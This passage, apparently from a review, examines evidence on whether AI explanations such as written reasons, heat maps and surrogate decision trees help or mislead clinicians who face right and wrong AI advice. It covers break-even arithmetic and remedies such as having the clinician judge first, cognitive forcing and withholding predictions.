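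The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if the AI were about to give them automatically. Including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, the figure for unsafe doses was 92%. The nurse's scripted arguments changed their minds only 5% of the time.

Every physician saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done as well without them. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians give a partial answer. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For an individual explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference too small to establish with 19 people. The extra attention went mainly to the recommended dose.

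The physicians had already chosen their own doses, so an extreme suggestion would have stood out immediately. The explanations could help them less because they were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, and so couldn't contain a flaw specific to the unsafe advice. A doctor has less to go on when judging a ward alarm than a dose, because "high risk" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and an 80% estimate is not obviously absurd the way a tenfold dose is.

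### Written reasons make wrong advice more convincing

The clearest evidence that explanations can do harm comes from a study of medical students. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 fourth- to sixth-year students 15 cases each, with five possible drugs to choose from. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. About half the students also saw its written reasons.

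The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the right drug.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The explanations made the advice more persuasive in both cases. They also made students more certain of their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

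Explanations made wrong advice more harmful, but most of the harm occurred even without them. Students whose first choice had been the right drug gave it an average probability of only 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation, and 21.3% after wrong advice with one. A hospital that removed explanations would therefore still have a serious problem with wrong advice.

Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and that readers take fluency as a sign that an answer is right. Their mathematical model assumes this equal fluency. In it, an explanation multiplies the weight a reader gives to the advice by e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the reader is swayed. If q is the same on average for right and wrong advice, explanations lead readers to give more weight to both. A tree gives a rule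 instead of written reasons, but the rule is equally tidy for right and wrong warnings, so it could also lead clinicians to give more weight to both.

Showing students that the AI was uncertain didn't clearly reduce the harm from explanations. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, students did worse with explanations, by 3.1 points if they saw the single recommendation and 6.6 points if they saw percentages. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages amplify the harm. But the standard errors are 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the difference between the two losses may be due to chance. Students who saw percentages also did better with wrong advice when there were no explanations (18.2% against 10.4%), and they were still slightly ahead with explanations (11.6% against 7.3%).

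Written reasons had a similar effect on people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether skin photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI gave correct advice on 10 of them. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy.

| What came with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
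|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Misleading written reasons were usually based on ambiguous features interpreted to fit the prediction, such as the irregular shape of a harmless mole treated as a sign of melanoma. They rarely included features that weren't in the photograph. A tree can't describe a feature misleadingly, but a cut-off can have much the same effect, because a breathing rate of 25 and one of 40 both count as "above 24".

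### When the gains run out

In Khanna's experiment, the explanations helped overall because the AI was right often enough:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points.

A less accurate AI would produce fewer gains of 6.3 points and more losses of 4.9. If these two effects stayed the same, the net gain at an accuracy of p would be 6.3p − 4.9(1 − p), which reaches zero at

p = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44.

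Explanations would then do more harm than good if the AI was right less than about 44% of the time. This break-even point could be as low as 19% or as high as 62% at the extremes of the confidence intervals for the two effects. The effects would probably also change with the AI's accuracy, because students who knew that the AI was usually wrong would take less notice of it.

The calculation also treats all changes in accuracy as equally important. Suppose a point lost through wrong advice matters k times as much as a point gained through right advice. The break-even accuracy becomes

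p = 4.9k / (6.3 + 4.9k).

| Cost of a point lost, relative to a point gained (k) | Accuracy the AI needs |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

At the experiment's 73% accuracy, explanations stop being worthwhile once k exceeds about 3.5. k could easily be that high if the AI's wrong recommendations tend to be for dangerous drugs, while its right ones mostly replace an acceptable drug with a slightly better one.

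For a ward alarm, p is the share of warnings that are right, which can be far below the network's overall accuracy when few patients deteriorate. In the earlier example, 40 warnings in 100 were right. With Khanna's effects and both kinds of error weighted equally, explanations would make decisions slightly worse, by 0.4 points. But a false warning often leads only to a few minutes of unnecessary checking. If k is 0.2, the same explanations produce a net gain equivalent to 1.9 points. If the hospital also shows a tree for patients the network considers safe, k would be high for those patients, because a convincing but wrong reason to leave a declining patient alone could do serious harm.

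These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because no one has measured in this way how explanations affect clinicians' responses to right and wrong ward alarms. A hospital could replace the 6.3 and 4.9 with results from its own clinicians.

In Khanna and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's high-confidence answers were right 74.4% of the time, barely more often than its answers overall. Showing explanations only when the AI is confident, one option they propose, may therefore not be much safer.

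### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose results look much better than the public's. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. The researchers describe the physicians as resilient and suggest that medical knowledge protects against wrong predictions.

The physicians may have had little accuracy to lose. Their task was much harder than the public's because they had to name the disease from a photograph without a short list to choose from. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice doesn't lower a doctor's score on a case she would have got wrong anyway. The public started at 69.7%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot.

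Xu and colleagues tried to account for this by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. This measure has the same weakness, because the AI was wrong on only two or three of each physician's 12 photographs. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those would miss them all about 70% to 80% of the time, even if she ignored the AI. More students may have been deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

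Other evidence on the same kind of task is less reassuring. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a dermatology study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice. Even the apparently resilient physicians in Xu's experiment seemed more vulnerable when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. When that answer came with written reasons, seeing it first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points.

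Among Khanna's students, greater knowledge seemed to make wrong explanations more harmful. The researchers divided students by how accurate and how confident they were before seeing the advice.

| Students | Effect of explanation, AI right | Effect of explanation, AI wrong | Net effect at 73% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.3 |
| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
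| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The break-even accuracy would be about 78% for accurate but unconfident students and 20% for inaccurate but confident ones. The comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, so these numbers are very uncertain. When the AI was wrong, it harmed the more accurate students more, but this difference was not statistically significant in a regression.

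Both experiments fit a simple explanation, which is that people can switch away from a right answer only if they started with one. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 14.4 points among students who had started with the right drug, but by only 1.3 points among those who had not. Experts can therefore look resilient in a study because they nearly always fail the task, or vulnerable because they usually get it right. An experienced intensive-care doctor judging whether a patient is deteriorating is probably closer to the expert who usually gets the task right.

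Expertise made no clear difference in the intensive-care studies. Years of experience did not reliably predict how closely the 86 doctors followed the AI's doses. In the simulated ward, physicians with less than five years of intensive-care experience stopped 79% of unsafe doses, and more senior ones stopped 83%. The junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%), so they either stopped an unsafe dose or referred it to a senior slightly more often.

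Familiarity with AI, a different kind of expertise, gave clinicians no clear advantage in Jacobs's experiment. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more useful and were more confident, but chose worse drugs.

### Some clinicians did worse with explanations

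Average results can also hide large differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each participant assessed 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might recall a similar scan.

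Participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement could easily be due to chance. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

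Nicolson's group also checked whether reliance was justified, which average error doesn't measure. They counted a decision as appropriate if the participant relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. Without explanations, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate, compared with 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on it more.

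In the ultrasound study, nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who later rated the explanations as helpful did tend to improve more, but there were only ten participants, so this link needs confirming. In the study of 86 intensive-care doctors, such ratings were unrelated to how closely doctors followed explained advice.

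The task was also unusual, because clinicians normally calculate fetal age from measurements and these participants had no training in judging it by eye. Since everyone completed the stages in the same order, practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

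Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

The acceptance figures do not support the conclusion that step-by-step reasons help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the time with the basic output. The steps may have helped more with correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation contained errors, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with the steps and 81.2% of the time with the basic output.

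GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, diagnosing 80% of cases correctly compared with 75% when simply asked for a diagnosis. That difference alone could add up to 5 percentage points to the accuracy of a radiologist who followed its advice. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. A surrogate tree can't improve accuracy this way, because fitting a tree to a network leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

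The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list chose that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage people from thinking of anything else. They cite research on fault trees (branching diagrams of possible causes) as evidence that longer lists create a stronger illusion of completeness. Surrogate trees raise the same concern, because a doctor who sees branches for breathing, blood pressure and age may be less likely to ask whether the patient has just had physiotherapy.

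### Why the results differ

The table compares explained advice with unexplained advice in four of the experiments. Positive numbers mean the explanation improved people's answers. Jacobs's scores are multiplied by 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Heat maps | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Mostly psychiatrists | Feature list | +0.3 | −3.6 |
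| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Written reasons | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Members of the public | Written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 |

For Jabbour's experiment, "right" and "wrong" stand for the standard and biased models. Neither the differences in that experiment nor those in Jacobs's are clearly distinguishable from zero. The larger effects come from written reasons shown to people with less expertise, so the table can't separate the effect of the format from that of the audience. Spitzer's radiologists also saw written reasons, and those who got them step by step were no more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. This hints that expertise matters, but the comparison rests on only four or five wrong diagnoses in each group.

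The AI's error rate affects the overall result even when an explanation has the same effect on each decision. The AI was right about 83% of the public's skin photographs, but only two-thirds of the recommendations in Jacobs's study were correct. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive will look better in the first setting. Participants may also learn how far to trust a model they use repeatedly, but Jacobs and colleagues prevented this by presenting each recommendation as the work of a different model.

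How easily people can recognise an error without an explanation depends on the task. An extreme drug dose is easy to recognise as wrong because it conflicts with what the doctor has just prescribed, but a wrong diagnosis from an X-ray may look reasonable, particularly if the clinician was already unsure.

Explanations seem most likely to help when checking them also tests the advice. For example, if a prescribing rule names a contraindication, the clinician can look for it in the patient's record and reject the drug if she finds it. With most lists of influential features, she can confirm that every listed fact is true and still not know whether the prediction is right. She can count a patient's breaths to check the respiratory rate used in a tree, but she still has to examine him to decide whether he is deteriorating.

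## What harm do misleading explanations do, and what reduces it?

Explanations seem to do the most harm when only the explanation or only the advice is right, because a sound explanation makes wrong advice easier to accept and a flawed one makes right advice easier to reject. The evidence comes from an experiment with doctors and medical students and a much smaller one with students of artificial intelligence, neither of which used trees.

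### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a short written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

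Three radiologists had rated the correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out X-ray features that would be relevant to that suggestion. An explanation could therefore score well by pointing to a real shadow on the lung, even if the AI had named the wrong disease. The researchers divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gives four cases because the AI's suggestion could be right or wrong in each half.

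| Case | AI's suggestion | Explanation | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Lower-rated | AI suggests a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helps readers spot the error |
| Confusing | Right | Lower-rated | AI identifies inhaled food or fluid, but the poor explanation puts readers off |
| Misleading | Wrong | Higher-rated | AI suggests bleeding into the lung, and the good explanation wins readers over |
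| Convincing | Right | Higher-rated | AI identifies pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it |

In the misleading case, participants agreed with the AI 10.1% more often with a written explanation than with none. Across all wrong AI suggestions, accuracy was 6.2% lower with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3% lower than with both. Participants' readiness to believe text helped in the confusing case, where they were 6.6% more accurate with text than with heat maps. When a heat map was right and the AI wrong, or the reverse, accuracy was 4.9% lower than with no explanation.

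These effects are modest, and some lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They report that one benefit remained significant. When the explanation matched the suggestion in quality, whether good or bad, participants who saw text and a heat map together were more accurate than those who saw no explanation, by 6.3% before the correction.

Kayser's group measured the explanations' clinical correctness, not their fidelity to the model. The radiologists compared each explanation with the X-ray but could not compare it with the model's reasons. A language component wrote the explanations from the image and the predicted finding. It was trained on radiologists' reports to produce what people usually write about such a finding, so it could write a clinically correct sentence that had little to do with why the model predicted the finding. The experiment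 therefore shows how readers respond to explanations that vary in clinical correctness, but not how they respond to unfaithful ones.

### Flawed explanations of right advice

In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues use "misleading" differently, to mean a flawed explanation given with correct advice, which is closer to Kayser's confusing case. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT to help. The simulated AI answered 13 puzzles correctly, with sound explanations for seven and, for the other six, explanations that fitted the answer but were irrelevant to the puzzle. In one of those six, the odd word out was "flowers" because all the other words were names of flowers. The AI chose "flowers" but claimed that the other words were colours.

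The students were less accurate on the puzzles with flawed explanations (p < 0.001), although the AI's answer was right every time and these puzzles were somewhat easier. A randomly chosen score on the puzzles with sound explanations would be higher than one on the puzzles with flawed explanations about 79% of the time. The weaker students lost more accuracy than the stronger ones. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a flawed explanation is worse than none.

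The students' confidence did not fall significantly (p = 0.086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students didn't notice the flaws in the explanations. But with only 22 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real fall. The researchers also suggest that students were satisfied with the explanations and so didn't check the answers. This doesn't fit the results well, because a satisfied student would have accepted the AI's answer and got the puzzle right. The errors are easier to explain if the flawed explanations made students reject good advice, which the researchers call a halo effect.

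### A true reason that the model did not use

Nobody has repeated Kayser's experiment with surrogate trees, so applying the four cases to the ward alarm is an inference. Suppose the tree explains the alarm by the man's breathing rate of 27.

| Case | Warning | Tree's reason | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | False, because a sensor slipped | She counts 16 breaths and dismisses the warning |
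| Confusing | Right, because his heart rhythm is becoming unstable | False, because a sensor slipped | She counts 16 breaths and may dismiss a warning she needs |
| Misleading | Wrong | True, because he is in pain | She counts 27 breaths and accepts the warning |
| Convincing | Right | True, because he has an infection | She counts 27 breaths and accepts the warning |

In the last two rows the doctor does the same check and gets the same result, but in one of them the warning is wrong.

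An unfaithful tree makes a false warning harder to recognize. Suppose a network gave a patient an 80% risk of deteriorating because the night staff had ordered 12 blood tests. They ordered so many only because the laboratory lost the first samples. The tree leaves out the blood tests and shows a breathing rate above 24 and a systolic pressure below 100. The doctor checks both and gets 27 and 94, which match the tree. But the patient is breathing fast because his wound hurts, and his pressure is low because of the epidural he was given for the pain. He isn't deteriorating. Because the readings match, the doctor accepts the warning and gives him a large volume of fluid that he doesn't need and that could strain his heart and lungs.

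If the screen had shown the number of blood tests, the clinician might have remembered the lost samples and discounted the warning. A faithful tree can also display a true fact alongside a wrong prediction about the patient. The unfaithful tree does extra harm because it leaves out the one fact that would have exposed the error and shows her a different true fact to check.

The check can feel much more informative than it is. Suppose 40 warnings in 100 are right, and that the patient is breathing fast in 39 of those 40 and in 56 of the 60 wrong ones. Once the doctor has confirmed the fast breathing, the chance that the warning is right is

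39 / (39 + 56) = 41%,

compared with 40% before she checked. Fast breathing may be a good sign of deterioration among patients in general, but it says little about which warnings are right if nearly everyone the network flags has it. The same kind of substitution worked on the law students who approved a biased bail model after seeing a surrogate with race and gender left out.

### Why readers stop at the explanation

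Misleading explanations do harm partly because people take a plausible explanation as a sign of an accurate model. Participants in Kayser's study thought they were using four different AIs, but the same classifier made all the predictions and was equally accurate throughout. They ranked the AI with written explanations highest on average, and judged the one with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text. The written explanations also led them to accept the most wrong suggestions.

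Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that step-by-step text makes an AI look like a reasoner, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but it cites a clinical study in which many participants overlooked explanations that prioritised opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This reaction would make even Kayser's revealing case misleading. A tree doesn't sound like a person thinking, so it may prompt less deference than text does, but a doctor who believes the network has found patterns beyond her knowledge could still excuse an odd branch.

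Another reason is that people may read an explanation instead of examining the case. In Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses) wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Everyone saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

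| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of gaze on the AI's advice | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of gaze on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average number of suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and worked mainly as reassurance. This is plausible but not certain. The explanations gave people more to read in the advice area, which alone could reduce the share of gaze on other areas. The average time spent on the shift plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the variation between people was large enough that the fall could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't report whether the suggestions people accepted were good ones. These explanations were faithful, since they came directly from the score that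 the scheduling program optimized, so if they did discourage checking, faithful explanations can do so too.

Kayser's timings are consistent with this account. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation and 42.8 seconds with a text explanation, but they spent no more time on incorrect explanations than on correct ones. If the flaws had prompted them to look harder at the image, they should have taken longer when the explanation was incorrect.

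The effort of checking probably matters as well. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer without it. A clinician can quickly check a tree's conditions, but checking the prediction itself takes about as much work as making it without the AI.

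### Which remedies have been tried on clinicians

Most of the proposed remedies have some evidence behind them, but few of the tests involved both clinicians and flawed explanations.

| Remedy | Tried on clinicians? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges first | Yes | Less deference in one experiment, but no better diagnosis in another |
| Forced pauses and similar prompts | Mostly on others | Mixed |
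| Explanations matched to the user's trust | Yes, in small groups | Better decisions |
| Two kinds of explanation together | Yes | Fewer errors than with text alone when the AI was wrong |
| Showing uncertainty | Yes, for staffing forecasts | Many misread it |
| Withholding wrong predictions | Yes | Less needless treatment than when they were shown, but no fewer missed treatments |
| Withholding a tree that disagrees with the model | No | Unknown |

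### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A doctor who has already committed to an estimate can compare it with the AI's. Xu's physicians deferred less to the AI when they made their own judgment first, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the researchers hadn't expected the order to matter so clearly for experienced clinicians.

A randomised trial of 70 US physicians found no advantage in diagnosing a case before seeing the AI's analysis (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Physicians who diagnosed written cases before seeing GPT-4's analysis scored 82%, those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those without AI scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on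 the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI scored higher alone than either group did with its help, so physicians risked little by relying on it, and the trial provides little evidence about wrong advice or misleading explanations. It did show that the AI's second opinion was less independent when physicians answered first. When GPT-4 received the physician's answer along with the case, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked alone. This makes its opinion less useful as a check on the physician's. A network whose only inputs are vital signs and laboratory results doesn't have this problem.

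Explanations can do harm even when people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Khanna's students all answered first, and GPT-4o's written reasons still made its wrong advice more damaging. On a ward, the alarm usually interrupts the doctor before she has formed a view. The hospital could still show her the warning, ask for her own estimate of the risk, and only then show her the surrogate tree, though no one appears to have tested that order.

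### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people who were not clinicians. The designs aimed to make people engage with the AI's explanations instead of glancing at them. Taken together, they reduced over-reliance compared with two simpler ways of showing explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may help least the people who most need them.

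Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter designs have improved decisions but made systems less pleasant to use. That drawback matters on a ward, where staff already override many alarms and could learn to click through prompts too.

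Researchers have trained clinicians in forcing strategies without using AI. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes on written cases. It also describes a study in which similar training didn't help medical students.

Clinicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with AI training diagnosed cases with a language model's help. Those who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received only sound ones. All the physicians had training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

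### Explaining only some cases

Cabitza and colleagues recommend explaining a model's advice only when the model is highly confident in it. Their experiment didn't test this, and it works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In Khanna's data, GPT-4o's confidence barely did.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used how much a user trusted the AI to decide when to show explanations. They recruited doctors online, 20 for each version of the system, and each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients. For every patient, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, gave a final answer, learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust in the AI out of 10. In a first experiment without explanations, doctors who had initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low,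 they rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system add a supporting explanation only when trust fell below 5, or a counter-explanation only when it rose above 8. A counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the AI's diagnosis might be wrong. Across the doctors and two groups of lay people who answered science questions, counter-explanations given when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing supporting explanations for every patient lowered the doctors' accuracy. In a further experiment with only lay people, a forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

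None of these explanations was faithful to how the AI worked. A program had decided at random whether each AI diagnosis would be right, and GPT-4o wrote reasons to fit. The doctors' decisions improved because the explanations appeared at the right moments.

A ward alarm would be harder to adapt in this way because doctors seldom learn within minutes whether a warning was right, and they are unlikely to rate their trust after each one. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from users' behaviour, but couldn't do so accurately enough. But a simple counter-explanation doesn't require a trust rating. In the worked example, a note beside the tree that pain and epidurals can also cause fast breathing and low blood pressure would have pointed the doctor towards the real cause. However, doctors might stop reading the note if it appeared with every alarm, and the counter-explanations in the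 experiment worked less well when people saw them every time.

### Showing uncertainty

Showing uncertainty only helps if people can read the display. The hospital staff in Rollwagen's study also saw forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences, with a shaded band around the line that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Many of them looked for the band's peak instead of its width, even with a note on how to read it. The staff scored about 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1 on finding the days that needed action, but only 0.28 to 0.50 on questions about uncertainty.

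The band also lowered their average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Confidence was unrelated to how well they did, so there is no sign that the drop made them more careful at the right times. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, and a busy doctor could fairly ask the same about a fidelity score.

Plain counts may work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening experiment in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as frequencies. A tree could show, for example, "the network flags 17 of 20 patients in this group". The doctor would still need to know that this count describes how often the tree matches the network, not how often the network's warnings are right.

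### Withholding the tree when it disagrees

No one has tested how clinicians respond when the software hides a tree that disagrees with the network about their patient. The closest evidence is about hidden predictions and comes from the team that ran the earlier experiment with biased models and heat maps.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to make treatment decisions for written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would hide the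 prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction could mean anything, but they may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, missed treatments were 2 points above the level without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users also differed in age, sex and profession.

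This was close to a best case, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and so knew which predictions to hide. A hospital doesn't know that in advance, but it can hide the tree for every patient where the tree and the network disagree. In the invented fidelity report, the tree failed to match 12 of the network's 50 alarms. If doctors took those 12 alarms less seriously because they came without an explanation, some patients could go untreated. A message such as "The tree does not match the model for this patient. The warning still stands" might help, but Jabbour and colleagues found that clear wording wasn't enough.

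Withholding also does not help the man with the lost blood samples, because the tree and the network both put him at high risk. To catch his case, the software would have to test the tree's reasons as well as its output. It could change his breathing rate to 16 and his systolic pressure to 120, leave everything else the same, and run the network again. If the risk stayed near 80%, the alarm would not depend on the two facts the tree uses, and the software could hide the tree or warn the doctor that something else was driving the prediction. Few real patients have normal vital signs and 12 blood tests in a night, so the network's prediction for such an unusual case might be unreliable. But the test takes only one more run of the network, and a hospital could try it on past alarms before showing any trees to doctors.

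## Should the tree replace the model instead of explaining it?

If a hospital can get a readable model that is about as accurate as its black-box predictor, it probably has little reason to keep the black box. Such a model often seems to exist for tables of vital signs, diagnoses and laboratory results, though it is more likely to be a simple formula or a set of curves than a single small tree. It is much less clear whether doctors would make better decisions with it. The most careful experiments on whether readable models improve decisions asked lay people to estimate apartment prices, and the results are discouraging.

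### The argument for replacing the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for replacement. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the second model always gave the same output, the hospital could use it alone and wouldn't need the black box.
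3. If it sometimes gives a different output, it is wrong about the black box for some patients.
4. A doctor who can't tell which patients those are can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.
5. A readable model avoids this problem, because the reader sees the model that makes the prediction.
6. For tables of meaningful features, a readable model can usually be about as accurate as a black box.

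Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions.

A surrogate that always matches the black box can replace it only if people can read the surrogate. The credit-risk trees that matched their models perfectly had hundreds of nodes, and few people would call a tree that large an explanation. The argument for replacement also fits global surrogates better than local ones, because the hospital would still need the network to build a local tree for each new patient.

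Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. But the software can check whether the two outputs agree for a given patient, so the doctor can tell whether that patient is in the tenth. Rudin also points out a harder problem, which is that the outputs can agree for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because all three are correlated, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant would then read, wrongly, that the model had flagged him for being black.

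The argument is weaker when it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. A doctor could have other reasons to trust the black box, such as a trial in which patients did better when staff used it.

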